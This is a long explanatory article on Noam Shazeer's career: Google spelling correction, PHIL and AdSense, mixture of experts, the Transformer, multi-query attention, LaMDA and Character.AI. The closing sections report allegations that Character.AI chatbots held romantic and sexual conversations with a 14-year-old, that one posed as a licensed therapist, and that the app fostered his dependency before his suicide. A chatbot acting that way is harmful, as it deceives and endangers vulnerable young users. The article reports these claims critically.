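# Noam Shazeer: his career at Google, Character.AI and OpenAI, and his views on AI

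## Who is Noam Shazeer, and what did he build in his first years at Google?

Noam Shazeer, born in Philadelphia in 1975 or 1976, is an American software engineer who has worked on language technology for most of his career. He joined Google at the end of 2000, left for a few years, and returned in 2012 to work on neural networks. In 2017 he and seven others published the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. He left again in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI with his colleague Daniel De Freitas. Google brought him back in August 2024 as one of three technical leads of its Gemini models. In June 2026 he announced his move to OpenAI, where he leads research on model architecture.

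Shazeer won a gold medal with a perfect score at the 1994 International Mathematical Olympiad, then studied mathematics and computer science at Duke University until 1998. While at Duke he worked on a program that solved crossword puzzles, according to *In the Plex* (Levy, 2011), a history of Google that draws on hundreds of interviews with its staff. He then started graduate school at Berkeley but dropped out.

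Shazeer first saw Google at a job fair in 1999. He didn't apply, because everyone he knew used the search engine and he assumed the company was already huge. A year later he sent in a résumé on a whim. He told this story to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, and said he had planned to work at Google for a little while and then have enough money to do AI research for as long as he liked. He hadn't thought of doing that research at a big company. Google gave every new engineer a mentor, and his was Jeff Dean, who had written much of the company's core software and later became its chief scientist.

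### The spelling corrector

Shazeer built a spelling corrector for search queries in his first few months at Google, according to *Spelling Corrections and Suggestions* in Google Guide, an independent manual to the search engine. Misspelling is a large problem for a search company. Nearly twenty years after introducing its first spell-checker, Google said that one in ten queries was misspelled, and people keep inventing new words and misspelling them in new ways.

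Shazeer's spelling corrector relied on the words Google found on web pages and in other people's queries, rather than on a dictionary. Dictionaries lack most names of people and places, so a corrector that uses one flags correct queries as errors. It also misses errors that happen to be real words, as in "untied stats", where the user almost certainly wanted "united states".

Such a system needs a language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In an example from University of Washington course slides, "I saw a van" should get a far higher probability than the similar-sounding "eyes awe of an". The simplest way to get such probabilities is to count how often short sequences of words occur in a large body of text.

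A spelling corrector that relied only on how common a query is would turn every odd query into a popular one, so it has to balance that against how likely the typing error is. Suppose a user types "untied stats". All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What the user may have meant | Times people mean this, per billion queries | Chance that it comes out as "untied stats" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
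| united states | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| untied stats | 20 | 19 in 20 | 19 |
| united stats | 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 4 |

The products add up to 73, so "united states" has a probability of 50/73, or about 68 percent, even though it requires two typing errors. The literal reading has a probability of 26 percent. If the phrase in the top row were less popular, the literal reading would be more likely and the corrector should leave the query unchanged.

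The table shows only the principle, as Shazeer and Dean describe his actual code only in outline. A patent application that he filed as sole inventor in April 2002 gives more detail about his approach. Shazeer's *Method of spell-checking search queries* (2013), a later patent from the same family, describes a method that takes a suspect word and a possible replacement and examines the contexts, or surrounding words, in which they occur. A context where the suspect spelling clearly dominates counts as evidence that the spelling is correct, and one where the replacement clearly dominates counts as evidence of an error. The method ignores unclear cases. With X contexts of the first kind and Y of the second, Y/(X + Y) estimates the chance that the word is a mistake.

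The web is full of misspellings too, so Shazeer adds a variant that compares two bodies of text, one better spelled than the other. If the replacement is more common relative to the suspect word in the better-spelled text than in the other, the suspect word is probably an error.

Dean tested the original system informally. Shazeer sent a demo link to the whole company, and Dean typed in every misspelled query he could think of, including "scrumbled uggs Bundict" for "scrambled eggs benedict". He told Patel that it "just nailed it every time", though his recollection doesn't measure the system's accuracy. The method also had weaknesses because it relied on usage. Google Guide reports that a search for a web designer named Mistrale brought up the suggestion "Mistral", because the system favored a common word over a rare name that resembled it. Google Guide also used to recommend "phonitick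 spewling" as a test query, until so many web pages had copied the example that Google stopped treating it as an error.

### PHIL and its clusters of words

Shazeer later agreed that the corrector was language modeling, but he told Patel that he never thought counts of word sequences would amount to artificial intelligence. The exciting approach at the time seemed to be Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which each link carries a probability. His next large project at Google was a Bayesian network.

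His partner was Georges Harik, one of Google's first ten employees, who had a doctorate in machine learning. Harik believed that compressing data is in many ways equivalent to understanding it, and a colleague, Ben Gomes, told him that Shazeer had similar ideas. In Levy's account, they stopped working on Google's overstretched operations and spent the next year and a half on the project, using about 2,000 servers, some 15 percent of the company's machines. Many colleagues thought this was a waste of two good engineers. Harik and Shazeer named the system Phil because it sounded friendly, and told those who wanted an acronym that it stood for Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner.

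Two patents describe it, both with Harik and Shazeer as the inventors. The US patent office granted US 7,231,393 in June 2007 and US 7,383,258 in June 2008, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Noam M. Shazeer*. The earlier one, *Method and apparatus for learning a probabilistic generative model for text*, covers learning the clusters. The later one covers matching documents to them and also describes the whole system at length.

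The word "grey" often appears with "elephant" or "skies", but "elephant" and "skies" rarely appear together. Harik and Shazeer (2008), in *Method and apparatus for characterizing documents based on clusters of related words*, explain this pattern with hidden clusters, which represent the ideas in a writer's mind. In their example, one cluster is active with probability 0.1. When active, it produces "elephant" with probability 0.5 and "grey" with probability 0.4, so the chance of getting both words this way is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 percent. Another cluster links "grey" to "skies". A text with both "elephant" and "skies" is rarer because it needs both clusters to be active at once.

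The system has to learn the numbers on the links. A neural network has corresponding numbers, called parameters, which it learns during training. Today's language models are neural networks with very many parameters.

In the model, if several active clusters link to the same word, each has an independent chance to produce it. With link weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the word fails to appear with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so it appears with probability 0.496. The model also accounts for length, since a query has two or three words and a web page may have a thousand. Each active cluster gets an activation level A, and a link of weight W then produces its word with probability 1 − e^(−AW). A higher A makes a cluster likely to produce more words, but the probability for each word never exceeds 1.

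Nobody tells the system what the clusters are. It learns them from query sessions, where a session is everything that one user typed into the search engine in one day. A session might contain "the graduate", "dustin hoffman" and "autism", which belong together, and also "fast cars", which doesn't. The learning goes like this:

1. The system begins with a single cluster that is always on and can produce any word. When a session has enough words in it, the system creates a new cluster that links to those words.
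2. For each session, it estimates which clusters were probably on, given the words in the session and the current link weights.
3. For each link, it combines the evidence from all the sessions and picks the weight that makes them most probable. It deletes links that turn out to be weak.
4. It adds links where a cluster was probably on and a new word turned up. A cluster that began with "california palo alto berkeley" can acquire "san francisco" from a session that reads "california berkeley san francisco".
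5. It goes back to step 2 and repeats.

The guesses about clusters and the weights depend on each other, so the procedure improves both through repetition. An exact calculation was impractical at Google's scale, so Harik and Shazeer used a shortcut that, in their words, passes evidence around the network in a "rapid if incorrect manner". It usually settles on a good answer, but this isn't guaranteed. One model trained on 595,417,600 sessions had 1,378,939 clusters. One of the largest was about jobs. It contained words such as "employment" and "careers" and had links to smaller clusters about salaries, education and jobs in India.

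To match a page to clusters, the system runs the model in reverse, following links from the words on the page back to every cluster that could have produced them. To save work, it quickly estimates how likely each one is and discards the unlikely ones. For the single word "office", this left 12 clusters out of more than a million. The system then switches the remaining clusters on and off one at a time, looking for combinations that make the words on the page probable. A cluster's probability is the total probability of the combinations in which it is on, divided by the total for all the combinations tried. Multiplying that by the cluster's activation gives its score, and the list of scores describes the page.

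The patent shows the system's results for the query "palo alto restaurants". The system found a general restaurant cluster, a cluster for San Jose and its neighbors (probability 0.68), and a narrower one (0.37) that contained the names of two Palo Alto restaurants, which it had learned from people's searches. It had also learned that "restaurants" becomes much more probable, around one in thirteen, once "palo alto" has appeared. Harik's idea about compression applies here because a word that is easy to predict takes fewer bits to store.

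Unlike a language model, PHIL ignored word order. Apart from fixed compounds such as "palo alto", it treated a text as a set of words, so "grey elephant" and "elephant grey" were the same.

### From PHIL to AdSense

In February 2003 the Google manager Susan Wojcicki proposed putting Google's ads on other publishers' web pages. These pages had no search query to show what the user wanted, so Google needed a way to identify what each page was about. PHIL could already do this. Levy reports that Harik and Shazeer took only a week to turn it into a system that matched advertisers' keywords to pages, so that an article on winter sports would yield "skis" and "hockey pucks". Dean helped merge it with Google's existing ad technology, another team worked on the self-service system for advertisers, and Google announced a pilot in March.

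The patent filings support this order of events. *Google's Second Most Important Algorithm?* (2018), an article on PHIL's patents, traces the system to a provisional application that Harik and Shazeer filed in October 2002, four months before Wojcicki's proposal. The full application of September 2003 lists nine uses, including matching ads to web pages, web search and filtering pornography. PHIL was a general attempt to work out the meaning of text, and it became profitable through advertising.

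The name AdSense has caused confusion about who deserves credit for the technology. It was originally the name of a product from Applied Semantics, a start-up with similar technology that Google bought in 2003 for $42 million in cash and 1 percent of Google's stock. Levy writes that Google took the name but kept its own technology, which was based on PHIL. Harik recalled that the system could place an offer of airline tickets next to news of a plane crash, but AdSense eventually brought in $10 billion a year.

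Paul Buchheit, another early Google engineer, also has a claim to the idea. By early 2003, he had a working pilot of a web-based email service that analyzed the text of emails and showed ads beside them. Buchheit demonstrated that ads matched to content could work, and Wojcicki called his technology "a great proof of concept", but Google's publisher program, AdSense, used the matching system that Harik and Shazeer built instead of his. The patents do little to separate their contributions, because some are joint. Patent Leaderboard lists Buchheit, Dean and Harik among Shazeer's co-inventors on a patent for serving ads relevant to a page's content. The patents also don't show how Harik and Shazeer divided the work on PHIL, and the memories of the project in Levy's book are mostly Harik's.

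### The years away

Shazeer first left Google before 2012, though profiles often treat his time there as unbroken until 2021. He told Patel, "I left Google for a few years," after Patel opened their interview by crediting both guests with 25 or nearly 25 years at the company. The year he left is not established. "A few years" before his return in 2012 suggests the late 2000s, but that is only an inference. His patents don't establish the date, because Google filed continuations of his early applications as late as September 2011.

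In 2012 Shazeer went to Google's offices for lunch with his wife, and they happened to sit next to Dean and the early members of Google Brain, the company's neural network research team. Dean told him he should think about deep neural nets, where the team was making good progress. Shazeer thought it sounded fun, so he returned to Google and joined the team.

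## What did he contribute to the Transformer and to large language models?

In *AI Transformed*, an interview with the AI newsletter The Batch, Shazeer said he had spent much of his first years at Google Brain on ideas that could never work because they were computationally inefficient. On today's chips, arithmetic is fast but moving data is slow. He came to look for ways to do the same thing with fewer computing resources, or something better with the same resources, and most of his well-known papers from Google Brain do one or the other.

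### Mixture of experts

An ordinary neural network uses every parameter to process every token, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token. Larger models also need more training text, so the total training computation grows roughly with the square of the model's size. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, avoided this with a mixture of experts, a model containing many subnetworks called experts. The idea dates from 1991, but they were the first to show large gains from running only a few experts at a time.

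Their layer sits inside a larger network and contains up to thousands of small sub-networks, the experts. It processes each token like this:

1. A gate multiplies the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) by a table of learned weights. This gives one score per expert, to which the gate adds a little random noise.
2. The gate keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
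4. Only those k experts run. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

If four experts score 3, 1, 0 and −2, and k is 2, the first two run, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The other two take up memory but need no arithmetic for this token. One of the team's models had 4,096 experts with about a million parameters each and ran four per token, so each token used about 4 million of the layer's 4 billion parameters.

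Chips are efficient only when they process many tokens together, and splitting a batch among thousands of experts leaves each with very few. The team therefore kept one copy of each expert and sent it tokens from all the machines at once. The gate also tended to settle on the same few experts, since frequently chosen experts learned faster and then scored even higher. The team added penalties for uneven use to the training objective. In a test with 256 experts, the busiest expert had nearly 18 times the average load without the penalties and 1.14 times with them. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, improved from 39.8 to 35.6.

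On a standard benchmark of about a billion words of news, the model with 4,096 experts had 24 percent lower perplexity than models that used the same amount of computation. It also narrowly beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, with 6 percent of the computation. That earlier result came from a paper Shazeer had also co-written. On 100 billion words, the best model had 68 billion parameters and 39 percent lower perplexity than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. The largest model, with more experts and 137 billion parameters, did worse than the best one.

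Shazeer and his colleagues wrote in 2017 that they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model. *Switch Transformers* (2021), with William Fedus and Barret Zoph as joint first authors and Shazeer as third, described a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The three put experts into a Transformer and ran only one per token, although Shazeer and his 2017 colleagues had conjectured that a gate couldn't learn without comparing at least two.

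The Switch design applies softmax to the scores of all the experts before discarding all but the highest. With the scores above, the top-scoring expert gets a weight of 0.84, which training can raise or lower. If the gate discarded the other scores before applying softmax, the remaining weight would always be 1, and training could not adjust it.

Fedus and colleagues compared their models with T5, a family of Google language models that Shazeer had also worked on. A 7-billion-parameter Switch model used as much arithmetic per token as a 0.2-billion-parameter T5 model but pretrained up to seven times faster. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model reached a given pretraining quality four times faster than the largest T5. These gains carried over only partly to other tasks. Extra parameters didn't fully make up for less computation on a question-answering test, where the 1.6-trillion-parameter model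 scored 87.7 and a 395-billion-parameter Switch model that used about ten times the arithmetic per token scored 89.6.

Many large models of 2025 and 2026 are mixtures of experts, though running a single expert per token has not become standard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company published in August 2025, has 128 experts in each layer and runs four of them for each token, so about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters are active at a time.

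### The Transformer

In the 2017 mixture-of-experts models, the experts sat between layers of an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a chip can't process all the tokens of a text at once. Shazeer told The Batch that when a chip multiplies a single vector by a table of weights, it spends 99 percent of the time reading the weights from memory. Reading them is efficient only if many tokens use them together.

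Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and relied on attention, which lets the model process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. The formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

- **Q, K and V** are tables with one row per token. The model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query and key serve to match tokens with each other, and the value holds the information that a token passes on.
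- **QKᵀ** compares every query with every key. It multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, which gives one relevance score for each pair of tokens.
- **dₖ** is the number of entries in a key, which was 64 in the paper's basic model.
- **Softmax** turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives a weighted average of the values.

Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of queries and keys are independent and vary by about 1, a sum of 64 products typically varies by about 8. Two tokens with scores of 8 and 0 would get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. When weights are that extreme, small changes to the parameters have almost no effect, so the model learns slowly. Dividing by 8 turns the scores into 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

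A single weighted average blurs different kinds of relevance together. The Transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head learns its own way to produce queries, keys and values, and the model combines their outputs. In one of the paper's examples, several heads link "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Other heads appear to link "its" to the noun it stands for. The basic model had eight heads. With the same amount of computation, a model with one head scored 0.9 points lower in translation than the best setting, and a model with 32 heads scored slightly lower than the one with eight.

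Like PHIL, attention by itself ignores word order. "Attention Is All You Need" added sine and cosine values, different at each position, to the token vectors so that the model could tell positions apart without learning extra parameters. Learned position vectors worked about equally well. Most current models use a later method, rotary embedding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.

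The main test was translation, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations on a scale up to 100.

| Model | English to German | English to French | Operations to train for German, in billion billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (Shazeer and colleagues) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 |
| Best earlier combination of several models | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 |
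| Basic Transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Large Transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

The basic model trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and the large one for three and a half days. Shazeer's own mixture of experts had been the best single model before the Transformer in this comparison. The basic Transformer beat it in German with a sixth of the computation, though not in French. (One passage of the paper gives the large model's French score as 41.0, but the abstract and the results table both have 41.8.)

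### Credit for the Transformer

"Attention Is All You Need" describes its eight authors' contributions in a footnote. It credits Shazeer with proposing scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position representation, and calls him "the other person involved in nearly every detail", alongside Ashish Vaswani. It credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to each other. Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer models. According to the footnote, all eight contributed equally and their names are listed in random order.

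Dot-product attention was already in common use, and "Attention Is All You Need" describes its scaled version as identical except for the scaling factor. Shazeer's contribution to scaled dot-product attention was therefore the division by √dₖ.

Levy (2024) spoke to all eight authors for *The Fateful Eight*, a Wired article that describes how Shazeer joined the project, when the team's model was only about as good as the best LSTMs. Shazeer was walking down a corridor when he heard Vaswani and Niki Parmar talking about self-attention, and thought it sounded like a great idea. (*Transformers*, a Financial Times account, puts Uszkoreit in that conversation instead of Parmar.) Shazeer then wrote his own version of the code. "I took the basic idea and made the thing up myself," he told Levy. His colleagues remembered that it worked much better, and that they then spent weeks removing or replacing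 parts to see which ones mattered.

These recollections date from about seven years later, but Shazeer's account has good support. Uszkoreit, who had started the project and had the strongest rival claim, told Levy that ideas like self-attention need a few experienced "magicians" to make them work at all. But in a footnote, "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) credits Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with building the software that replaced the team's earlier code, "greatly improving results". So Shazeer's rewrite was one of at least two major changes to the code, and no published account separates their effects.

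An early draft of "Attention Is All You Need" listed Shazeer first, which surprised him. The authors then chose a random order, and Vaswani came first in the published paper.

Shazeer has also claimed some influence on OpenAI, which built its GPT models on the Transformer. Axios HQ's *Character.AI CEO* quotes him as saying, "I think I got OpenAI started on that path," and mentions public talks he gave on how to scale up models. In Levy's account, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever saw the opportunity soon after the paper came out and suggested his colleague Alec Radford work on it. Both accounts could be true, but Shazeer is the only source for his claim.

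### Multi-query attention

Kaiser told Levy that around the time of the paper, Shazeer proposed to Google's executives that they abandon the search index and train a huge Transformer instead. Even Kaiser thought the idea was ridiculous at the time. One practical obstacle was that Transformers were quick to train but slow at inference.

During training the whole text is known, so the model can process every position at once. When it generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next. Each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, which the model stores to avoid recomputing them. The chip must read this store from memory at every step, and it spends most of its time waiting for data.

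Shazeer (2019) proposed a small change he called multi-query attention in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, a paper he wrote alone. Each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention stores 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 numbers per token, where the last 2 counts the key and the value. At 2 bytes per number, that is 512 KiB per token, or 4 GiB for a text of 8,192 tokens. If the heads in each layer share a single set of keys and values, the model needs 32 times less memory for them, or 16 KiB per token and 128 MiB for the whole text. Sixteen users with texts of this length would then need 2 GiB instead of 64 GiB.

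Shazeer tested the method on a translation model with eight heads. He widened other parts of the network so that both versions had 211 million parameters.

| | Ordinary attention | Multi-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per token (microseconds) | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Time to write one token (microseconds) | 46 | 3.8 |
| BLEU, choosing the likeliest token at each step | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| BLEU, comparing four candidate translations | 28.4 | 28.5 |
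| Perplexity of a separate language model | 29.9 | 30.2 |

Generating text was twelve times faster, with a very small loss of quality. The obvious alternatives, using fewer heads or smaller keys and values, raised the language model's perplexity to between 30.9 and 31.2. The models were small, though, and the speed test used texts of only 128 tokens.

Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, developed a compromise in which groups of heads share keys and values. They found that its quality was close to that of ordinary attention and its speed close to that of multi-query attention. They also showed how to convert an existing model to multi-query attention with 5 percent of its original pretraining computation. With eight groups, the store in the example above would take 1 GiB. This grouped version is common in current models. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 64 query heads and eight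 sets of keys and values per layer.

### Gated layers and "divine benevolence"

After attention, each Transformer layer passes every token separately through a small feed-forward network. The original version multiplies the token's vector x by a table of weights, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second table. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of this with a gated layer, a component that Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016. His SwiGLU version is:

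(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

W, V and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and this V is unrelated to the values in attention. Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth variant of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying entry by entry, so each entry in one set of results scales the matching entry in the other. Because this design uses three tables instead of two, Shazeer made them narrower to keep the amount of computation the same.

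SwiGLU lowered perplexity by about 4 percent, and a similar layer called GEGLU lowered it slightly more. Results on language-understanding tasks were noisy but mostly favored the gated versions. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), a broader comparison that Shazeer co-wrote, also found that GEGLU clearly improved performance, while several other changes to the same part of the network worsened it. SwiGLU became the most widely used gated layer in large language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), and gpt-oss-120b uses a form of it.

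Shazeer did not explain why the gated layers worked. "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence," he wrote. Four years later, Garfinkle (2024) asked him in *Character.AI’s Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI* why large language models work at all, and he gave the same answer. He compared the field to alchemy, or to chemistry in the Middle Ages, saying that people experiment, form intuitions that are sometimes good, and scale up what seems to work.

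Shazeer could calculate in advance how much less data a chip would have to move with multi-query attention, but he had to train the models to find out how it would affect translation quality.

### Recognition

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) includes Shazeer among its innovators, as chief executive of Character.AI. It was the magazine's first such list (Jacobs, *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, September 7, 2023).

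The National Academy of Engineering elected Shazeer as a member in February 2026, according to his Wikipedia biography, *Noam Shazeer*. Caltech's *Shouleh Nikzad and Joseph Shepherd Elected to the National Academy of Engineering* (2026) reported that membership is for outstanding contributions to engineering research, practice or education, and that the academy chose 130 members and 28 international members that year.

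## Why did he leave Google to found Character.AI, and what became of it?

Shazeer left Google in late 2021 because it wouldn't release LaMDA, a chatbot that he and his colleague Daniel De Freitas wanted the public to use. LaMDA grew out of an earlier chatbot called Meena.

### Meena and LaMDA

De Freitas started the project on the side around 2018, while he was an engineer at YouTube, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal article republished by Fox Business. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) first introduced the chatbot, called Meena, to the public. De Freitas is listed on that paper as Adiwardana, another of his surnames. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. For each reply, it generated 20 candidates and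 chose the one it scored as most probable.

The team asked crowd workers whether each of Meena's replies made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. When someone writes that they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a remark about Roger Federer is specific. The score, called SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. The team also tested a dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Its replies made sense 70 percent of the time but were never specific, so its SSA was 35 percent.

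In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, humans scored 86 percent on SSA, Meena 79 percent and the best of the other chatbots 56 percent. Across versions of Meena, SSA rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. This suggested that making a chatbot better at predicting text would be enough to make it better at conversation, which was a good argument for building a bigger one.

These conversations were short, though, and until the team added a rule against repetition, Meena repeated itself toward the end of even these about a third of the time. In one, a user who had mentioned being depressed asked for a joke, and Meena kept returning to the same punch line until the user wrote that they must have broken Meena.

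De Freitas and his team built Meena with some help from Shazeer, though press accounts such as International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* often credit Shazeer with building it. He isn't one of the Meena paper's eleven authors, but the acknowledgments thank him for feedback on drafts and for help with the project. Meena's developers also used software he had co-written and Adafactor, a memory-saving training method he had published with Mitchell Stern in 2018. According to the Journal, he joined the project only after the paper.

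His part in LaMDA is clearer, since *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) lists him fourth of 60 authors. The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Google pretrained it on 1.56 trillion words, using 1,024 of its own chips for 58 days. The model used a kind of gated layer that Shazeer had tested in 2020.

Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation much more than its safety and accuracy, so the team trained it further on crowd workers' ratings. The finished system drafted several replies, discarded those it rated unsafe, checked claims with tools such as a search system, and ranked the remaining replies. These changes improved LaMDA on every measure, though it stayed below human level on safety and on support for its factual claims.

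LaMDA could also play a role with very little instruction. The team gave it a single opening line in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest, and raters found that 91 percent of its replies fit the role. Only 65 percent were helpful, and about 30 percent contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source. Character.AI later turned this role-playing ability into a product.

Thoppilan and colleagues warned that people extend social expectations to humanlike systems even when they know the systems aren't human. They also wrote that their safety ratings didn't measure harms that develop slowly, such as a user's growing dependency. Shazeer was one of the paper's 60 authors, and it's impossible to tell whether he wrote or shaped those passages.

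### The argument over a release

Shazeer thought chatbots would change how people search the internet and use computers, and he said so in an internal memo titled "Meena Eats the World". He predicted that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' summary of the Journal's account.

He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, then tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives did not release it to the public. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai showed only two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA played Pluto and a paper airplane.

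Gaurav Nemade, who co-wrote the Meena paper and was a product manager on the project until 2020, told the Journal that Google's leaders had refused even a limited release of Meena, saying it didn't meet the company's safety and fairness principles. Some employees were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016.

Google was also concerned about its reputation. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied that it had fired her and criticized the research. People familiar with the company told the Journal that such disputes had made executives wary that a public demo could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue. A chatbot that replaced search, as Shazeer's memo predicted,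 would also have threatened that business.

A Google spokesman replied that the pair's work was interesting, but there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. Much of the rest of this account comes from unnamed people, and both founders declined to speak to the Journal. But Shazeer gave the same basic reason in a January 2023 video interview, saying the two had decided they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

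Pichai personally asked both men to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left anyway and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, based partly on the technology they had worked on. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has since said that the company was too timid about releasing AI products.

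### What Character.AI built

Character.AI opened to the public on the web in autumn 2022 and released a mobile app in May 2023. Users chat with "characters", which may be fictional people, celebrities or roles such as an interviewer. They can also make their own by writing a name, a description and a definition, and share them or keep them private. The service is free, with a faster premium version for $9.99 a month.

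Investors put more than $150 million into Character.AI in March 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Entrepreneur. The court papers discussed below give a total of $193 million, which probably includes an earlier round. Google supplied computing power through its cloud business and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. By 2025 the app had more than 20 million monthly users, many of them young, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*.

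A free service with very long conversations needs cheap inference. In June 2024 Character.AI explained on its research blog how it had built on multi-query attention, Shazeer's method for shrinking the store of keys and values:

- All its attention layers used multi-query attention.
- Most layers looked back only 1,024 tokens, and about one in six looked at the whole conversation.
- Neighboring layers shared a single store of keys and values.
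- The system kept the store between a user's messages, so it rarely had to process the whole conversation again.
- The model did its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

The second and third changes shrink the store much further. In the earlier example of a 32-layer model and a text of 8,192 tokens, multi-query attention reduced the store to 128 MiB. If a sixth of the layers keep all the tokens and the others keep an eighth of them, the store shrinks to 1/6 + (5/6 × 1/8), or 27 percent of that, about 35 MiB. Sharing between pairs of layers halves it to roughly 17 MiB. Character.AI reported that its cost of serving users had fallen by a factor of 33 since late 2022.

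### Are companion chatbots good for people?

Shazeer made his public case for companion chatbots mostly on podcasts in 2023. He expected them to be very helpful to people who are lonely or depressed. He also argued that a company can launch an artificial friend much sooner than an artificial doctor, because a doctor must not give false information, while a friend is entertainment and making things up is part of the fun. He preferred to release a general system quickly and let users work out what to use it for.

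His critics reject the idea that a friend is a low-risk use of AI. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, argues that Character.AI designed its chatbots to feel like people, and points to its slogan "AI that feels alive". Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of using the app, made a similar argument to a US Senate committee. In written testimony, Garcia (2025) cites two of Shazeer's 2023 interviews and objects to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

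Shazeer's arguments about loneliness and entertainment are hard to reconcile. If a chatbot matters enough to a depressed person to help them, it can probably also hurt them, and then its mistakes are no longer harmless fiction. Letting users decide what a product is for also works less well when many of them are children. But a few terrible cases among 20 million users don't show that the app does more harm than good. Neither Shazeer's interviews nor the lawsuits measure how often it helps or harms people.

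### The 2024 deal with Google

On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced a deal with Google. Google took a non-exclusive license to its language models, hired both founders and several key employees, and gave up its convertible note. Character.AI remained a separate company and kept its app. Shazeer returned to Google to work on AI models and soon became one of the technical leads of Gemini.

Google paid Character.AI a reported $2.7 billion for a license, and also gained Shazeer, De Freitas and other researchers. Headlines often treat the sum as what Google paid for Shazeer, which is partly right. The Journal article quoted by OODA Loop describes Character.AI as floundering by then, and reports that people inside Google widely saw his return as the main reason for the payment. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes a payment of more than $2 billion for Shazeer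 and part of his team.

Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $1 billion would have been only 37 percent of the total, so most of the money went to others. As a founder, he had a large stake in the company, so some of what he received was presumably for his shares rather than his future work.

Deals of this kind let a large company obtain a start-up's staff and technology without buying it, and so may avoid a merger review. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid such a review. The inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to any action. Google replied that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI, which remained a separate company.

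### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia filed her lawsuit in federal court in Florida in October 2024. She sued Character Technologies, Google and its parent company Alphabet, as well as Shazeer and De Freitas personally.

Her complaint alleges that her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. He also talked to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a real therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

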